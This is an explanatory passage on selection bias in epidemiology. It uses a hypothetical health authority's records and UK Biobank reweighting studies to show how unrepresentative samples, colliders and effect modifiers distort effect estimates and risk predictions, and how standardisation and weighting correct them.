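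### Differences and ratios

Researchers often report an effect as a *risk ratio*, the risk with the programme divided by the risk without it, instead of as a difference in percentage points. The same sampling gap can bias one of these measures but not the other.

A programme that multiplies everyone's risk by 0.9 would lower it from 10% to 9% in advantaged people and from 20% to 18% in disadvantaged people. The average risk would fall from 11% to 9.9% in the records and from 14% to 12.6% in the population. The risk ratio is 0.9 in both, but the risk difference is 1.1 percentage points in the records and 1.4 in the population. An authority that used the records to plan for 100,000 people would therefore underestimate the benefit by 300 cases, whereas it overestimated the benefit of the shift-work programme by 900.

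| What the programme does | Risk difference in records | Risk difference in population | Risk ratio in records | Risk ratio in population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents 4 cases per 100 advantaged people and 1 per 100 disadvantaged | 3.7 | 2.8 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Prevents 3 cases per 100 in both groups | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Cuts everyone's risk by a tenth | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The formula also works for risk ratios if *s* and *p* stand for the disadvantaged share of *cases* without the programme, because a risk ratio gives more weight to people at higher risk. Disadvantaged people account for 18% of these cases in the records and 57% in the population. The shift-work programme has a risk ratio of 0.95 for them and 0.6 for everyone else, so the bias is (0.18 − 0.57) × (0.95 − 0.6), or about −0.14. This matches the table, where the risk ratio is 0.66 in the records and 0.80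 in the population. Someone using the records would therefore estimate that the programme cuts illness by about a third, when it cuts it by a fifth.

An overall *odds ratio*, which many statistical models produce, can vary with the mixture of people even when the odds ratio within each group does not. If a programme halved the odds of illness in both groups, the overall odds ratio would be only slightly above 0.5, at about 0.503 in the records and 0.505 in the population.

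A claim that disadvantage "does not modify the effect" is incomplete without the scale on which the effect is measured. Someone estimating how many cases a programme will prevent needs the risk difference, even if the study reports a ratio.

### Bias from a collider

The estimates discussed so far are right for the people in the records and wrong only for the population. Selection can also make an estimate wrong for the people in the records. In 2022 Haidong Lu and three colleagues proposed calling the first problem *type 2 selection bias* and the second *type 1 selection bias*. Type 2 comes from restricting a study to one level of an effect modifier, as when a study enrols only advantaged people. Type 1 comes from restricting it to one level of a *collider*, which is a variable affected by two others.

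As an example of type 1, suppose a programme has no effect. A thousand people join it, a thousand do not, and 10% of each group fall ill. Everyone who joins gets a health record. People who don't join get one only if they see a doctor, which 80% of the ill and 40% of the healthy do.

| | Ill people with a record | Healthy people with a record | Risk of illness in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined the programme | 100 | 900 | 10% |
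| Did not join | 80 | 360 | 18% |

A researcher who has only the records will conclude that the programme nearly halves the risk. Having a record is the collider, because joining the programme and falling ill both lead to it. Among people who did not join, illness is one of the main reasons for having a record, so illness is more common in those with records than in non-joiners as a whole. This bias does not depend on disadvantage, and the estimate would be wrong even if the records matched the population perfectly on income.

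Restricting a study to a collider does not always distort the comparison. *Relationship between Collider Bias and Interactions on the Log-Additive Scale* (2023) shows that the association survives if the exposure multiplies the chance of selection by the same factor whether or not the person has the outcome. In the example, joining multiplies the chance of having a record by 1.25 for ill people and 2.5 for healthy people, which is why the bias appears. Had joining doubled the chance for both, from 40% to 80% for the ill and from 20% to 40% for the healthy, the risk in the records would have been 18% in both groups. Both risks would be too high, but the programme would correctly appear useless. (If a programme did work, this condition would protect its odds ratio but not its risk difference.)

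Selection can also bias an estimate when it depends on factors related to the exposure and the outcome, rather than on the exposure and outcome themselves. *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004) describes a volunteer study of smoking and heart disease. Some people volunteer because they lead healthy lives, and others because heart disease runs in their family. Smokers are less likely to volunteer for the first reason, so smokers who do volunteer are more likely than other volunteers to have a family history of heart disease. Smoking would then tend to look more dangerous among volunteers than it is.

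Volunteering cannot cause this problem in a trial that randomly assigns treatment after people agree to take part, because the assignment cannot have affected who agreed. Dropping out still can, for example, if side effects drive away some treated patients and worsening illness drives away others, leaving a misleadingly healthy treated group.

Some datasets may have both types at once. *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias* (Mathur and Shpitser, 2024) discusses an Indian study of COVID-19 vaccination in 583 visitors to a testing clinic and 55 hospital patients. Fully vaccinated people had far lower odds of infection (odds ratio 0.17, 95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.26). But cautious people may be more likely both to get vaccinated and to get tested, and people who have been near someone with symptoms are more likely both to get tested and to be infected. Adjusting for age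 and other illnesses barely changed the result, which is reassuring only if those characteristics account for the important reasons for both testing and infection. Data on contact with symptomatic people could have helped show whether the estimate was biased.

A programme can also change who is in the data. Mathur and Shpitser imagine a company that offers flexible hours to reduce sick days. If the scheme leads employees with chronic illnesses to stay, the workforce will become sicker, and average sick days may hardly fall even if the scheme helps everybody. Comparing current employees under the two policies would show how average sick days differ across the company's workforce, but not the effect on any fixed set of people. A health programme that kept disadvantaged patients from dropping out of the records would create the same problem.

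### A dispute over the name

Researchers disagree about whether an error that comes only from an effect modifier counts as selection bias. In 2004, Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins proposed reserving the term for bias from conditioning on a common effect. By that definition, the authority's 3.7 points involve no selection bias, only a failure of generalizability, or *external validity*.

The narrow definition misses errors that occur only when the treatment has an effect. In 1977 Sander Greenland described a cohort in which loss to follow-up was unrelated to the exposure, so it could not have created a false effect, but it still distorted the size of a real one. Hernán (2017), in *Invited Commentary*, revisited this example and accepted that selection bias can arise without a collider, provided the exposure has an effect and its association with the outcome differs between the kinds of people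 who are selected and those who are not.

*A potential outcomes approach to selection bias* (Kenah, 2020) gives a definition that covers both cases. Roughly, a cohort study has no selection bias if, among people with the same exposure and the same measured characteristics, being in the study is unrelated to the outcome they would have under that exposure. The authority's records meet this condition if the analysis accounts for disadvantage, but not otherwise.

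Mathur and Shpitser also consider both errors but use a causal diagram to test for each separately. They criticise Lu and colleagues' rule for finding type 1 bias because it misses cases where the outcome alone affects selection. Suppose a programme halves the risk of an illness from 20% to 10%, and ill people are twice as likely as healthy people to have a record. Among people with records, the risk is then 33% without the programme and 18% with it. The 10-point effect looks like a 15-point effect, even though having a record is not a collider in a simple diagram of the situation. In *The evolution of selection bias in the recent epidemiologic literature*, Lu, Howe and colleagues (2025) welcomed the new rules, particularly for situations where the treatment affects selection.

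Researchers still define "selection bias" differently. *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* uses the term for any error from an unrepresentative sample, while *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* limits it, in causal work, to bias from colliders. A reader who finds "no evidence of selection bias" in a paper should check which error the researchers looked for.

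The broad definition is more useful to someone who has to act on an estimate, but the two mechanisms are still worth distinguishing because they can cause different errors and need different remedies. If a treatment does nothing for anyone, its average effect is zero in any mixture of people, so an effect modifier cannot produce a false discovery, but a collider can. Giving disadvantaged people more weight can correct the mixture, but it would not correct the estimate for the useless programme in the table above.

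### Whether studies of causes need representative samples

In a 2013 commentary, Kenneth Rothman and two colleagues advised against representative samples. They argued that such samples produce statements about a particular population at a particular time, whereas science seeks general statements about nature, which come from careful control of confounding.

Elwood (2013), in *On representativeness*, largely agreed. A study has to get cause and effect right for its own participants before it matters whether the result applies elsewhere. Doctors routinely treat patients based on trials done years earlier in other countries, and geneticists apply findings from fruit flies to people. Elwood thought that UK Biobank could meet its aims despite its low participation rate, because comparisons among its volunteers could still be valid. But he considered representativeness critical in studies that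 measure how common something is. In a rebuttal, *When it comes to scientific inference*, Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch (2013) said they were pleased that the invited replies agreed with their position.

The bias formula helps show where this argument holds. The average effect in a sample is a weighted average of the effects in each group, so a treatment that helps or harms both groups will have an average effect in the same direction in any mixture of them. Studying British doctors could therefore establish that smoking causes lung cancer, even though they did not resemble the British population, because smoking causes it in other people too. The mixture can reverse the direction of an effect only if the treatment helps one group and harms the other. For example, suppose a programme prevented 2 cases per 100 advantaged people and caused 4 per 100 disadvantaged people. If disadvantaged people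 made up 10% of the records but 40% of the population, the programme would prevent a net 1.4 cases per 100 people in the records and cause a net 0.4 per 100 in the population.

That defence does not cover collider bias, which can distort the comparison within the sample itself. Elwood's requirement of a valid comparison excludes such bias in principle, but a study of volunteers may not be able to meet it. For example, heavy drinkers who sign up for a long health study may be unusually healthy for heavy drinkers. Reweighting UK Biobank to resemble the eligible population has reversed the sign of some associations, so an association found among volunteers may have the wrong sign.

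The argument also fails for the size of an average effect. The programme prevents illness in both the records and the population, but it prevents 3.7 cases per 100 people only in the records, and the authority needs the size of the effect for its budget. Elwood's exception should therefore also cover the number of cases a programme prevents in a population, which depends on who lives there, just as the number of cases does.

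Degtiar and Rose cite work showing that the error from an unrepresentative randomised trial can exceed the error from confounding in an observational study, so generalizability is not always the secondary concern that Elwood took it to be. An authority choosing between a well-controlled trial of prosperous volunteers and a less well-controlled study of its own residents should compare the likely sizes of the two errors.

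Rothman, Hatch and Gallacher (2014), in *Representativeness is not helpful in studying heterogeneity of effects across subgroups*, extended the case to research on how effects vary. They have a point. Suppose the authority randomly assigned half of each group to the shift-work programme and measured the difference between the two groups' effects, which is truly 3 points. With 1,000 people sampled in proportion to the population, the margin of error would be about 8.9 points either way. It would be about 8.4 points with 500 people from each group, and about 16 with 900 advantaged and 100 disadvantaged people. The unrepresentative samples that health researchers actually get are usually more like the 900 and 100 split.

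Unlike Rothman, Kenah sees a strong argument for inclusive recruitment, because even a study without selection bias supports conclusions only about people who were eligible to join it. If a bring-your-own-device study requires participants to own a watch, researchers cannot calculate from its data how the treatment affects people without one.

### How uncertain subgroup effects are

To use the formula, a researcher needs the gap in shares and the difference in effects. The gap is usually easy to get from a census, but the difference in effects is much harder to get, and under-sampling makes it harder still.

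The true effect in disadvantaged people is 1 point, but an estimate from the authority's 1,000 records would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way. A standard test for a difference between the groups would detect the real 3-point difference only about 7% of the time, and would falsely indicate one 5% of the time if there were none. A negative result is therefore almost no evidence that the effects are equal. To have an 80% chance of detecting the average effect of 3.7 points, the authority would need about 1,900 people with the same mix of groups. To have the same chance of detecting the difference between the groups, it would need about 58,000, or about 16,000 if half of them were disadvantaged.

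Positive results also warrant caution. A researcher who tests twenty characteristics that have no influence on the effect should expect to find one "significant" effect modifier by chance. When a small study finds a real difference, it usually overestimates it, because only an overestimate would have been large enough to be significant. For the authority's test to come out positive, the estimated difference would have to be at least 16 points, more than five times the true difference.

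A real trial shows how little a difference between sample and population can matter, and how thin the evidence on effect modifiers can be. Seamans and colleagues used data from PREMIER, which randomised 810 American adults at risk of high blood pressure to lifestyle programmes or a comparison group. As a target population they took 478 Americans from another study who met the trial's entry criteria. Smokers were 4.8% of the trial and 17.4% of the target population, and Black people were 34.4% and 24.3%. Both characteristics appeared to modify the effect. (Neither is a measure of socioeconomic position, though the arithmetic is the same.)

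Despite these gaps, the estimated effect hardly changed. In the trial, the programmes lowered systolic blood pressure by 4.2 mmHg (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 5.7). After Seamans and colleagues adjusted for both characteristics, the estimate for the target population was also 4.2 (2.5 to 6.0). When they treated the target population's race as unknown, it was 4.0. This is unsurprising given the formula. The racial gap was 10 percentage points, so race alone would have shifted the average by 1 mmHg only if the effect differed by about 10 mmHg between Black participants and others, which is more than twice the average effect.

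But the trial had only 39 smokers, 17 of them Black. Any estimate of how the programmes work in smokers comes from those 39 people, and the adjusted result gives them more weight than they had in the trial. The target population also included only people who could have joined the trial, so the agreement between the two figures doesn't show that the estimate holds for anyone else.

When researchers cannot estimate the effect in disadvantaged people precisely from the data, they can still calculate what different values would imply for the population effect. Suppose the authority trusts its figure of 4 points for advantaged people and assumes only that disadvantaged people gain between 0 and 4 points. The population effect is then between 2.4 and 4 points. If the programme would be worth its cost at 2.4, the authority can go ahead without knowing more. If it would be worth its cost only above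 3, the authority needs better evidence about disadvantaged people, and a larger sample with the same mix of advantaged and disadvantaged people would be an expensive way to get it.

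## Correcting an effect estimate for the missing groups

The shift-work programme prevents an estimated 3.7 cases per 100 people in the authority's records, but it would prevent only 2.8 per 100 in the population. Researchers can correct the estimate by standardisation or weighting. The only extra information they need is the census figure that 40% of residents are disadvantaged, as long as the 100 disadvantaged people in the records respond to the programme as other disadvantaged residents would.

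### Standardisation

*Standardisation* means estimating the effect in each group and averaging the estimates, weighted by each group's share of the target population. In the records, the effect is 4 points for advantaged people and 1 point for disadvantaged people. These groups make up 60% and 40% of the target population, so the corrected average is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8 points.

Real analyses usually involve several characteristics, and the groups soon become too small. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 groups, which is more than the authority has records. Researchers therefore fit a regression model of the outcome, use it to predict everyone's risk in a population dataset with and without the programme, and average the differences. The model has to let the programme's effect vary with each characteristic that might modify it. A regression that only controls for disadvantage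 assumes the same effect in both groups, and would give 3.7 again if half of each group had received the programme.

### Inverse probability weighting

*Inverse probability weighting* gives each person in the records a weight proportional to one divided by the probability that someone like them ends up in the sample. Of the residents the authority invited, 2.5% of the disadvantaged people and 15% of the others reached the analysis. Each disadvantaged person in the records therefore stands for 40 invited residents (1/0.025), and each advantaged person for about 6.67 (1/0.15). Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, so we can divide both by ten. The resulting weights, 4 and 0.67, average 1 across the 1,000 records.

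Suppose the authority had given the programme to a random half of each group. The table shows the expected number of people who fall ill.

| | Weight | Ill with the programme | Ill without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged | 4 | 9.5 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Advantaged | 0.67 | 27 of 450 | 45 of 450 |
| Everyone, unweighted | | 36.5 of 500 (7.3%) | 55 of 500 (11%) |
| Everyone, weighted | | 56 of 500 (11.2%) | 70 of 500 (14%) |

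The risk difference is 3.7 percentage points without the weights and 2.8 with them. The weights also recover the population's 14% risk and risk ratio of 0.80.

Few researchers have a list of everyone who could have joined. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* (Nguyen, Ackerman and colleagues, 2018) describes methods for more common situations. If researchers have a separate dataset that represents the population, they combine it with the study data and fit a model that predicts which dataset a person came from. They then weight each person in the study by the predicted odds of coming from the population dataset. If the authority added a random 1,000 residents to its 1,000 records, the combined file would contain 400 disadvantaged people from the population and 100 from the records, so each disadvantaged person in the records would get a weight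 of 400/100 = 4. Each advantaged person would get 600/900 = 0.67.

The simpler formula for the weights, one over the predicted probability of being in the study, is right only when researchers can identify the study's participants within the population dataset. Researchers can easily misapply it to the combined file, where it would give weights of 5 and 1.67 and an incorrect estimate of 3.25 points.

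The weights have to account for every characteristic that modifies the effect and is distributed differently in the sample and the population. *Sensitivity analysis for an unobserved moderator* (Nguyen, Ebnesajjad and colleagues, 2016) points out that they need not include characteristics that only predict the outcome. When it is unclear whether a characteristic modifies the effect, both papers advise treating it as though it does, and the later one notes that trials usually lack the statistical power to tell.

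If the treated and untreated groups in a trial differ by chance, the 2018 paper recommends correcting the imbalance before weighting the whole trial to match the population. Weighting the two groups separately can make them differ on characteristics that the population dataset does not record.

Standardisation depends on a model of the outcome, and weighting depends on a model of who gets into the sample. Using both is worthwhile because a large disagreement between their estimates suggests that at least one of the models is wrong.

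### The loss of precision

A weighted estimate relies heavily on the few people with large weights, so it is less precise than the size of the sample suggests. The *effective sample size* is the size of an unweighted sample that would be about as precise. The usual formula is:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The authority's weights add up to 100 × 4 + 900 × 0.667 = 1,000. Their squares add up to 100 × 16 + 900 × 0.444 = 2,000. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000² / 2,000 = 500, half the number of records. *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses* (Schoeler, Speed and colleagues, 2023) uses an equivalent formula for weights that average 1, *n* / (1 + the variance of the weights). The variance here is 1, so this formula also gives 500.

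Even 500 is a little too high, because the formula depends only on the weights and ignores that illness is less predictable among disadvantaged people, whose risk is closer to 50%. Weighting widens the margin of error on the programme's effect from about 3.5 points either way to about 6.6, which is what a representative sample of about 380 people would give.

With so few records, the correction may make the estimate less accurate. The uncorrected estimate has a bias of 0.9 points and a typical error, counting both bias and chance, of about 2.0 points. The weighted estimate has a typical error of about 3.3 points, all of it due to chance. The typical errors would be equal at around 10,000 records collected in the same way. With 100,000 records, weighting would clearly be better, with a typical error of 0.3 points instead of 0.9.

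It would be sensible for the authority to report both estimates with their margins of error. It should not treat 2.8 cases per 100 people as a precise figure, but that is no reason to budget for 3.7, because it knows whether 3.7 is too high or too low.

### When the corrected estimate is right

Both methods are used to estimate effects in people who are not in the data, so both need assumptions that cannot be fully tested with the data. Some of these have little to do with sampling. The comparison within the sample has to be sound, because weighting a confounded comparison gives a confounded answer for a different mixture of people. The programme also has to be the same in the study and in the area where the authority will run it. If the study's staff telephoned people before each appointment and the authority doesn't plan to, weighting cannot recover the effect of the programme without the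 calls.

Researchers also have to measure the characteristics accurately and in the same way in both datasets. For example, an area index in the records is a poor match for household income in a census. One person's treatment must not affect other people's outcomes, or must affect them in the same way in the sample and the population. This is doubtful for a vaccine that stops people infecting their neighbours. Any models used for the correction also have to be correct.

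The other two conditions concern who gets into the sample. *Exchangeability* requires that people in the sample would benefit as much, on average, as people outside it with the same measured characteristics. *Positivity* requires that every relevant kind of person in the target population had some chance of being sampled.

Suppose that a third of disadvantaged people are online, and that the programme prevents 2 cases per 100 of them but only 0.5 per 100 of those who are offline. The average for disadvantaged people is still 1 per 100, and the population average is still 2.8. Suppose also that people could join the study only through a website, so all 100 disadvantaged people in the records are online.

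| | Calculation | Cases prevented per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate | 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 | 3.8 |
| Weighted estimate | 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 | 3.2 |
| Truth | 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 | 2.8 |

Weighting removes 0.6 points of a 1-point error. The authority would have no warning of the remaining 0.4 points, because the share of disadvantaged people in the weighted records would exactly match the census.

The condition that fails depends on what the authority has measured. If it has measured only disadvantage, positivity seems to hold because some disadvantaged people joined. But exchangeability fails because internet access is an unmeasured effect modifier, and those who joined gain more than those who did not. If the authority also measures internet access, people with the same measured characteristics are exchangeable, but positivity fails. Offline people have no chance of being in the sample, so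 their weights are undefined and weighting cannot correct for their absence.

Excluding a group does not always bias an effect estimate. *Data integration in causal inference* discusses a study that could not recruit anyone from a certain area. According to the review, this is acceptable if location is not among the characteristics needed for exchangeability. Similarly, recruiting through a website would not bias the estimate if the programme worked equally well for disadvantaged people with and without internet access.

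#### A few people with very large weights

Near-failures of positivity are also a problem. Suppose 10 of the 100 disadvantaged people in the records were offline and the authority knew this. Offline disadvantaged people make up 26.7% of the population and 1% of the records, so each would need a weight of 26.7. The weighted estimate would be right on average, but those ten people would have more than a quarter of the total weight, and the effective sample size would be about 130.

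Researchers often cap very large weights to limit this random error. If the authority capped them at 10, its effective sample size would rise to about 435, but the estimate would move back up to about 3.3 because the missing people would count for less than their share. Researchers who cap weights should report the results with and without the cap.

#### People whom the study did not reach

If nobody in a group had any chance of joining, the authority can estimate the effect for only the people it did reach. Advantaged people and online disadvantaged people make up 73% of the population, and the programme prevents about 3.6 cases per 100 of them. This estimate is correct for them, but it leaves out the people who gain least. *Efficient and Robust Transfer Learning of Optimal Individualized Treatment Regimes* similarly notes that dropping people with extreme probabilities of inclusion shifts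 the target population.

The other option is to extrapolate. A regression model can produce a prediction for people unlike anyone in the data, but that prediction comes from the model's assumed shape. Extending a trend in age by a year or two may be reasonable. For a yes-or-no characteristic such as internet access, there is no trend to extend if everyone in the sample is online.

The authority can instead calculate the population effect for a range of possible effects among offline people. The population effect is 2.67 plus 0.267 times the effect in that group. If offline people gain between 0 points and the 2 points that online disadvantaged people gain, the population effect lies between 2.7 and 3.2. That range includes the true effect and might be narrow enough for a decision.

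### Sensitivity analysis for a modifier missing from the population data

Often the study has recorded an effect modifier but the population dataset has not. The 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues describes a typical case. A trial of help with quitting smoking measured how addicted people were to cigarettes, so the researchers could estimate how the effect varied with addiction. But the national survey that represented the target population did not measure addiction, so they did not know how addicted that population was.

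A *sensitivity analysis* handles this by trying a range of values for the unknown quantity. Suppose the authority runs a new study that includes enough offline people to estimate effects of 4 points for advantaged people, 2 for online disadvantaged people and 0.5 for offline disadvantaged people. The census records disadvantage but not internet access. If *q* is the share of disadvantaged people who are offline, then:

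population effect = 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × [2 × (1 − q) + 0.5 × q] = 3.2 − 0.6q

The authority might learn from phone companies or a local survey that *q* is probably between 0.5 and 0.8. The population effect is then between 2.7 and 2.9, so for most purposes the authority doesn't need to know more about internet access.

The 2018 paper gives a more general procedure. The researcher finds the population average of each modifier recorded in both datasets, and chooses a plausible range for the average of the modifier missing from the population data. The researcher then uses a regression on the study data to estimate how the effect varies with each modifier. Combining these figures gives an estimate of the population effect at each end of the range. The researcher adds confidence limits and plots the estimates against the unknown average. The procedure assumes that the modifiers act in a simple additive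 way.

Analysts can also weight the study sample to match the population on the shared characteristics before fitting the regression. In simulations by Nguyen and colleagues, this gave some protection when the regression model was wrong, but increased the random error. They generally recommend the weighted version, but consider the unweighted results sufficient if the weighted and unweighted results agree.

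One illustration of the procedure uses artificial data that imitate a real trial of two HIV treatments with about 933 participants. The target population was people diagnosed with HIV in the United States in 2006. Severe immune suppression affected 46% of trial participants and seemed to modify the treatment effect, but the population data did not record it. In the trial, the newer treatment raised the count of CD4 immune cells by about 36 more than the older one. When the assumed share of people with severe immune suppression in the population varied from 20% to 60%, the unweighted method gave estimates from 36.2 (95% confidence interval 25.9 to 46.6) to 39.3 (30.0 to 48.6). In this example, the unknown share changed the estimate by only about 3 cells, much less than the uncertainty due to the trial's size, which made each confidence interval roughly 20 cells wide.

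This method needs data on the modifier from the study itself, because researchers otherwise cannot estimate how strongly it changes the effect. The 2016 paper also proposed an analysis for modifiers that nobody had measured, even in the study, but the 2018 paper corrects this and concludes that the approach does not extend to them. For such modifiers, researchers can still assume values for both the modifier's strength and its distribution, as in the calculation for offline people above, but the answer then depends much more on the assumptions.

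### Reweighting UK Biobank

The best evidence on how weighting performs in practice comes from UK Biobank, whose participants were healthier and better off than the people it invited. Schoeler and colleagues built weights from the Health Survey for England, an annual survey of a random sample of households. In 2024, van Alten and colleagues built another set from the 2011 census. A year later, van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting for volunteer bias in GWAS increases SNP effect sizes*, applied the census weights to genetic data. (A GWAS, or genome-wide association study, tests a very large number of genetic variants, called SNPs, for association with a trait.)

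| Study | Source of weights | UK Biobank participants analysed | What it compared | Effective sample size after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoeler and colleagues, 2023 | 21,816 people in the Health Survey for England | Up to 283,749 | Genetic results for 19 traits | 36% |
| van Alten and colleagues, 2024 | 687,491 people in the census | 491,268 | 21 associations between personal characteristics | 32% on average |
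| van Alten and colleagues, 2025 | The same census weights | Up to 376,900 | Genetic results for ten traits | 38% on average |

The 2024 study is the most direct test because it compared the corrected results with the census. It used ten characteristics recorded both for participants and in the census, including education, employment, housing, car ownership, region and self-reported health. A model with 4,820 candidate predictors, made from the categories of these characteristics and their combinations, estimated each person's chance of taking part. After weighting, 24.7% of participants did not own their home, up from 10.1% and close to the 26.4% in the eligible population. The share reporting poor health rose from 4.4% to 8.5%, compared with 9.3% in the census.

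Before weighting, all 21 associations differed between UK Biobank and the census. In the census, people in poor health were about 50 percentage points less likely than other people to have paid work, compared with about 30 points in UK Biobank. Some associations had the wrong sign in UK Biobank. For example, people born before 1950 were about 5 points more likely than younger people to report poor health in the census, but about half a point less likely in UK Biobank.

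Weighting removed 87% of the bias on average in associations between pairs of yes-or-no characteristics, and 78% in associations between characteristics with more values, such as age and years of education. These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the weights came from a model that included the characteristics being compared. When van Alten and colleagues rebuilt the weights without the two characteristics in each yes-or-no pair, they removed about 69% of the bias. This lower figure is a better guide for a researcher studying something the census doesn't record, though it may still be too high for an outcome weakly related to the characteristics in the weights.

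For outcomes the census doesn't record, there is no known correct estimate to compare with the weighted one. For example, people who did no physical activity had a 34% higher death rate than the most active people before weighting, and about double the most active people's rate after weighting. This large change is consistent with inactive volunteers being unusually healthy, but the study provides no way to confirm that the weighted figure is closer to the truth.

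The effective sample size also depended on how the researchers calculated it. In the 2024 study, it was 200,810 (41% of the original sample size) based on the weights alone, but averaged 156,698 (32%) based on the actual precision of the associations. This is the same kind of gap as the one between 500 and 380 in the authority's records.

#### Two sets of weights

The genetic studies show how much corrected results can depend on the choice of weights. Schoeler and colleagues based their weights on 14 variables, including some that the census doesn't cover (income, smoking, drinking and body mass index). The weights removed an average of 91% of the bias in the correlations between those variables. Weighting shrank the estimated effect by at least a fifth in 25% of 1,690 genetic associations and enlarged it by at least a fifth in 17%. The direction of the effects did not change.

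Van Alten and colleagues mostly found larger effects when they applied the census weights. The effects of known genetic variants grew by 11% on average for years of education and by 18% for weekly alcoholic drinks, but shrank by 16% for breast cancer. The standard errors also grew, by between 40% and 87%, so the estimates from 376,900 volunteers were about as precise as those from a representative sample of 143,222 people.

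The two sets of weights sometimes gave different estimates. Schoeler and colleagues' weights lowered the heritability of body mass index, the share of its variation that the genetic variants account for, from 24% to 19%. The census weights left it at 23% to 24%. The 2025 paper gives good reasons to prefer the census weights. They come from a much larger and more complete source, include region, and match the area from which UK Biobank recruited. But they leave out smoking and income, so neither set is clearly better for every question.

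Genetic data can also be used to check the weights without a census. Genes outside the sex chromosomes do not determine whether someone is male or female, so if they appear to predict sex, it is probably because different kinds of men and women volunteered. Perfect weights would remove this false signal. The census weights reduced it only from 1.13% to 0.95%. Schoeler and colleagues' weights reduced it from 2.1% to 1.2%, which was no longer distinguishable from zero, but the estimate was too imprecise to show that their weights worked better. Both results suggest that volunteers differ from other people in ways the weights do not capture, and the 2025 paper mentions personality as a possible example.

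*Inclusion bias affects common variant discovery and replication* reports more encouraging results from a biobank that recruits patients from the UCLA health system. Healthcare use and measures of social circumstances helped predict who enrolled. When the researchers weighted for these differences, they reproduced more of the genetic associations known from other studies, even though weighting reduced the effective sample size. But weighting enrolled patients to resemble all of the health system's patients cannot represent people who never received care there.

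#### Associations and effects

Chiolero cites the UK Biobank studies as evidence that selection can bias effect estimates. The studies show that the concern is serious, but they mostly compare associations. The association between poor health and paid work, for instance, mixes the effect of illness on employment, the effect of employment on health, and the influence of age and education on both. Weighting can recover the association in the population without showing how much of it is causal.

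Among these studies, the Mendelian randomisation in the 2023 paper comes closest to estimating effects. It uses genetic variants as stand-ins for an exposure to estimate what the exposure does. Only two of 234 such estimates changed significantly after weighting. This is mildly reassuring, although weighting also made the estimates less precise, so real changes are hard to detect.

The studies also cannot separate the two errors that Mathur and Shpitser distinguish, one from colliders and the other from effect modifiers. Weights can correct both if they include the right information, so a weighted estimate may differ from an unweighted one for either reason. *Using Negative Control Outcomes to Detect Selection Bias in Mendelian Randomization Studies* confirms that either error can also bias Mendelian randomization.

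In the earlier example, a useless programme appeared to nearly halve the risk of illness because everyone who joined had a record, while only 80% of ill and 40% of healthy non-joiners did. Weights of 1 for joiners, 1.25 for ill non-joiners and 2.5 for healthy non-joiners would remove this false effect, because the 80 ill and 360 healthy non-joiners in the records would then count as 100 and 900. But to calculate those weights, the authority would have to know how the chance of having a record depends on both joining the programme and falling ill, not just how it depends on disadvantage.

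## Tracing the gap into a predictive model

Suppose the health authority trains a model on its 1,000 records to identify people likely to fall ill next year. Under-sampling can make the model's predictions too low on average, and it can make them imprecise for disadvantaged people.

Poor access to care can cause two more errors. Diagnoses may be missing from disadvantaged people's records, so these people look healthier than they are. Their illness may also go undiagnosed, which produces a wrong *label*, the recorded outcome the model learns to predict. Both errors persist even if the records contain the right share of disadvantaged people.

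### When the model has no information about disadvantage

If nothing in the records is related to disadvantage, the best prediction for every person is the average risk in the records.

| | Predicted risk | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Advantaged people | 11% | 10% |
| Disadvantaged people | 11% | 20% |
| Whole population | 11% | 14% |

This model is perfectly calibrated in the records, where 11% of people fall ill, as it predicts. Testing it on more records from the same source would therefore reveal no problem. In the population, however, 27% more people fall ill than it predicts.

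The prediction for disadvantaged people is 9 percentage points too low, but under-sampling accounts for only 3 of those points. A model trained on a representative sample, still without information about disadvantage, would predict 14% for everyone, which is 6 points too low for disadvantaged people because of the missing input.

Most real datasets contain something related to disadvantage, such as an address, but including it in the model may help less than expected. Suppose 80% of disadvantaged people and 20% of advantaged people live in deprived areas, and the area itself does not affect risk. In the records, only 80 of the 260 people in deprived areas are disadvantaged, and 13% of the 260 fall ill. In the population, 73% of people in those areas are disadvantaged, and 17% fall ill. A model trained on the records would predict a 13% risk for people in deprived areas. Including the area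 would raise the model's average prediction for the population only from 11% to 11.5%, because under-sampling has weakened the link between living in a deprived area and falling ill. If the authority offered help to everyone with a predicted risk above 15%, nobody would qualify.

#### Cancer in UK Biobank

UK Biobank illustrates how far a sample's average can be from the population's. Li, Dite and colleagues (2025), in *Cancer incidence inconsistency between UK Biobank participants and the population*, followed 466,163 participants with no history of cancer when they joined. Over a median of 12 years, 47,535 developed cancer. About 52,840 would have done so at national rates for people of the same age, sex and year of birth. The ratio of observed to expected cases is 0.90 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.91).

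The ratio was 0.87 in the least deprived quarter of participants and 0.97 in the most deprived quarter. It would be easy to conclude that the deprived volunteers were almost typical and the prosperous ones were not. But Li and colleagues compared both groups with the same national rates, which make no allowance for deprivation. The 0.97 means that the most deprived participants had nearly as much cancer as the average person of their age and sex. It does not show that they had as much as other deprived people. If deprived people in the country as a whole had 10% more cancer than average, for example, the deprived participants would have had 12% less than their peers. If the least deprived people had 10% less than average, the prosperous participants would have had only 3% less than theirs. On those assumptions, the deprived volunteers would be the less typical group. (The groups are also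 quarters of UK Biobank, which under-samples deprived areas, so its most deprived quarter is better off than the country's.)

A model that learned its average risk from UK Biobank, and was otherwise correct, would predict about 10% too few cancers in the country. A model that was accurate for the country would seem to predict 11% too many when researchers tested it on UK Biobank. Li and colleagues think this may be why some models of lung and colorectal cancer appeared to overestimate risk there. The error varies by cancer, so no single correction would fit them all. Rates of cervical, lung, oesophageal, and head and neck cancer were more than 30% below national rates, while prostate cancer and melanoma rates were about 20% above them.

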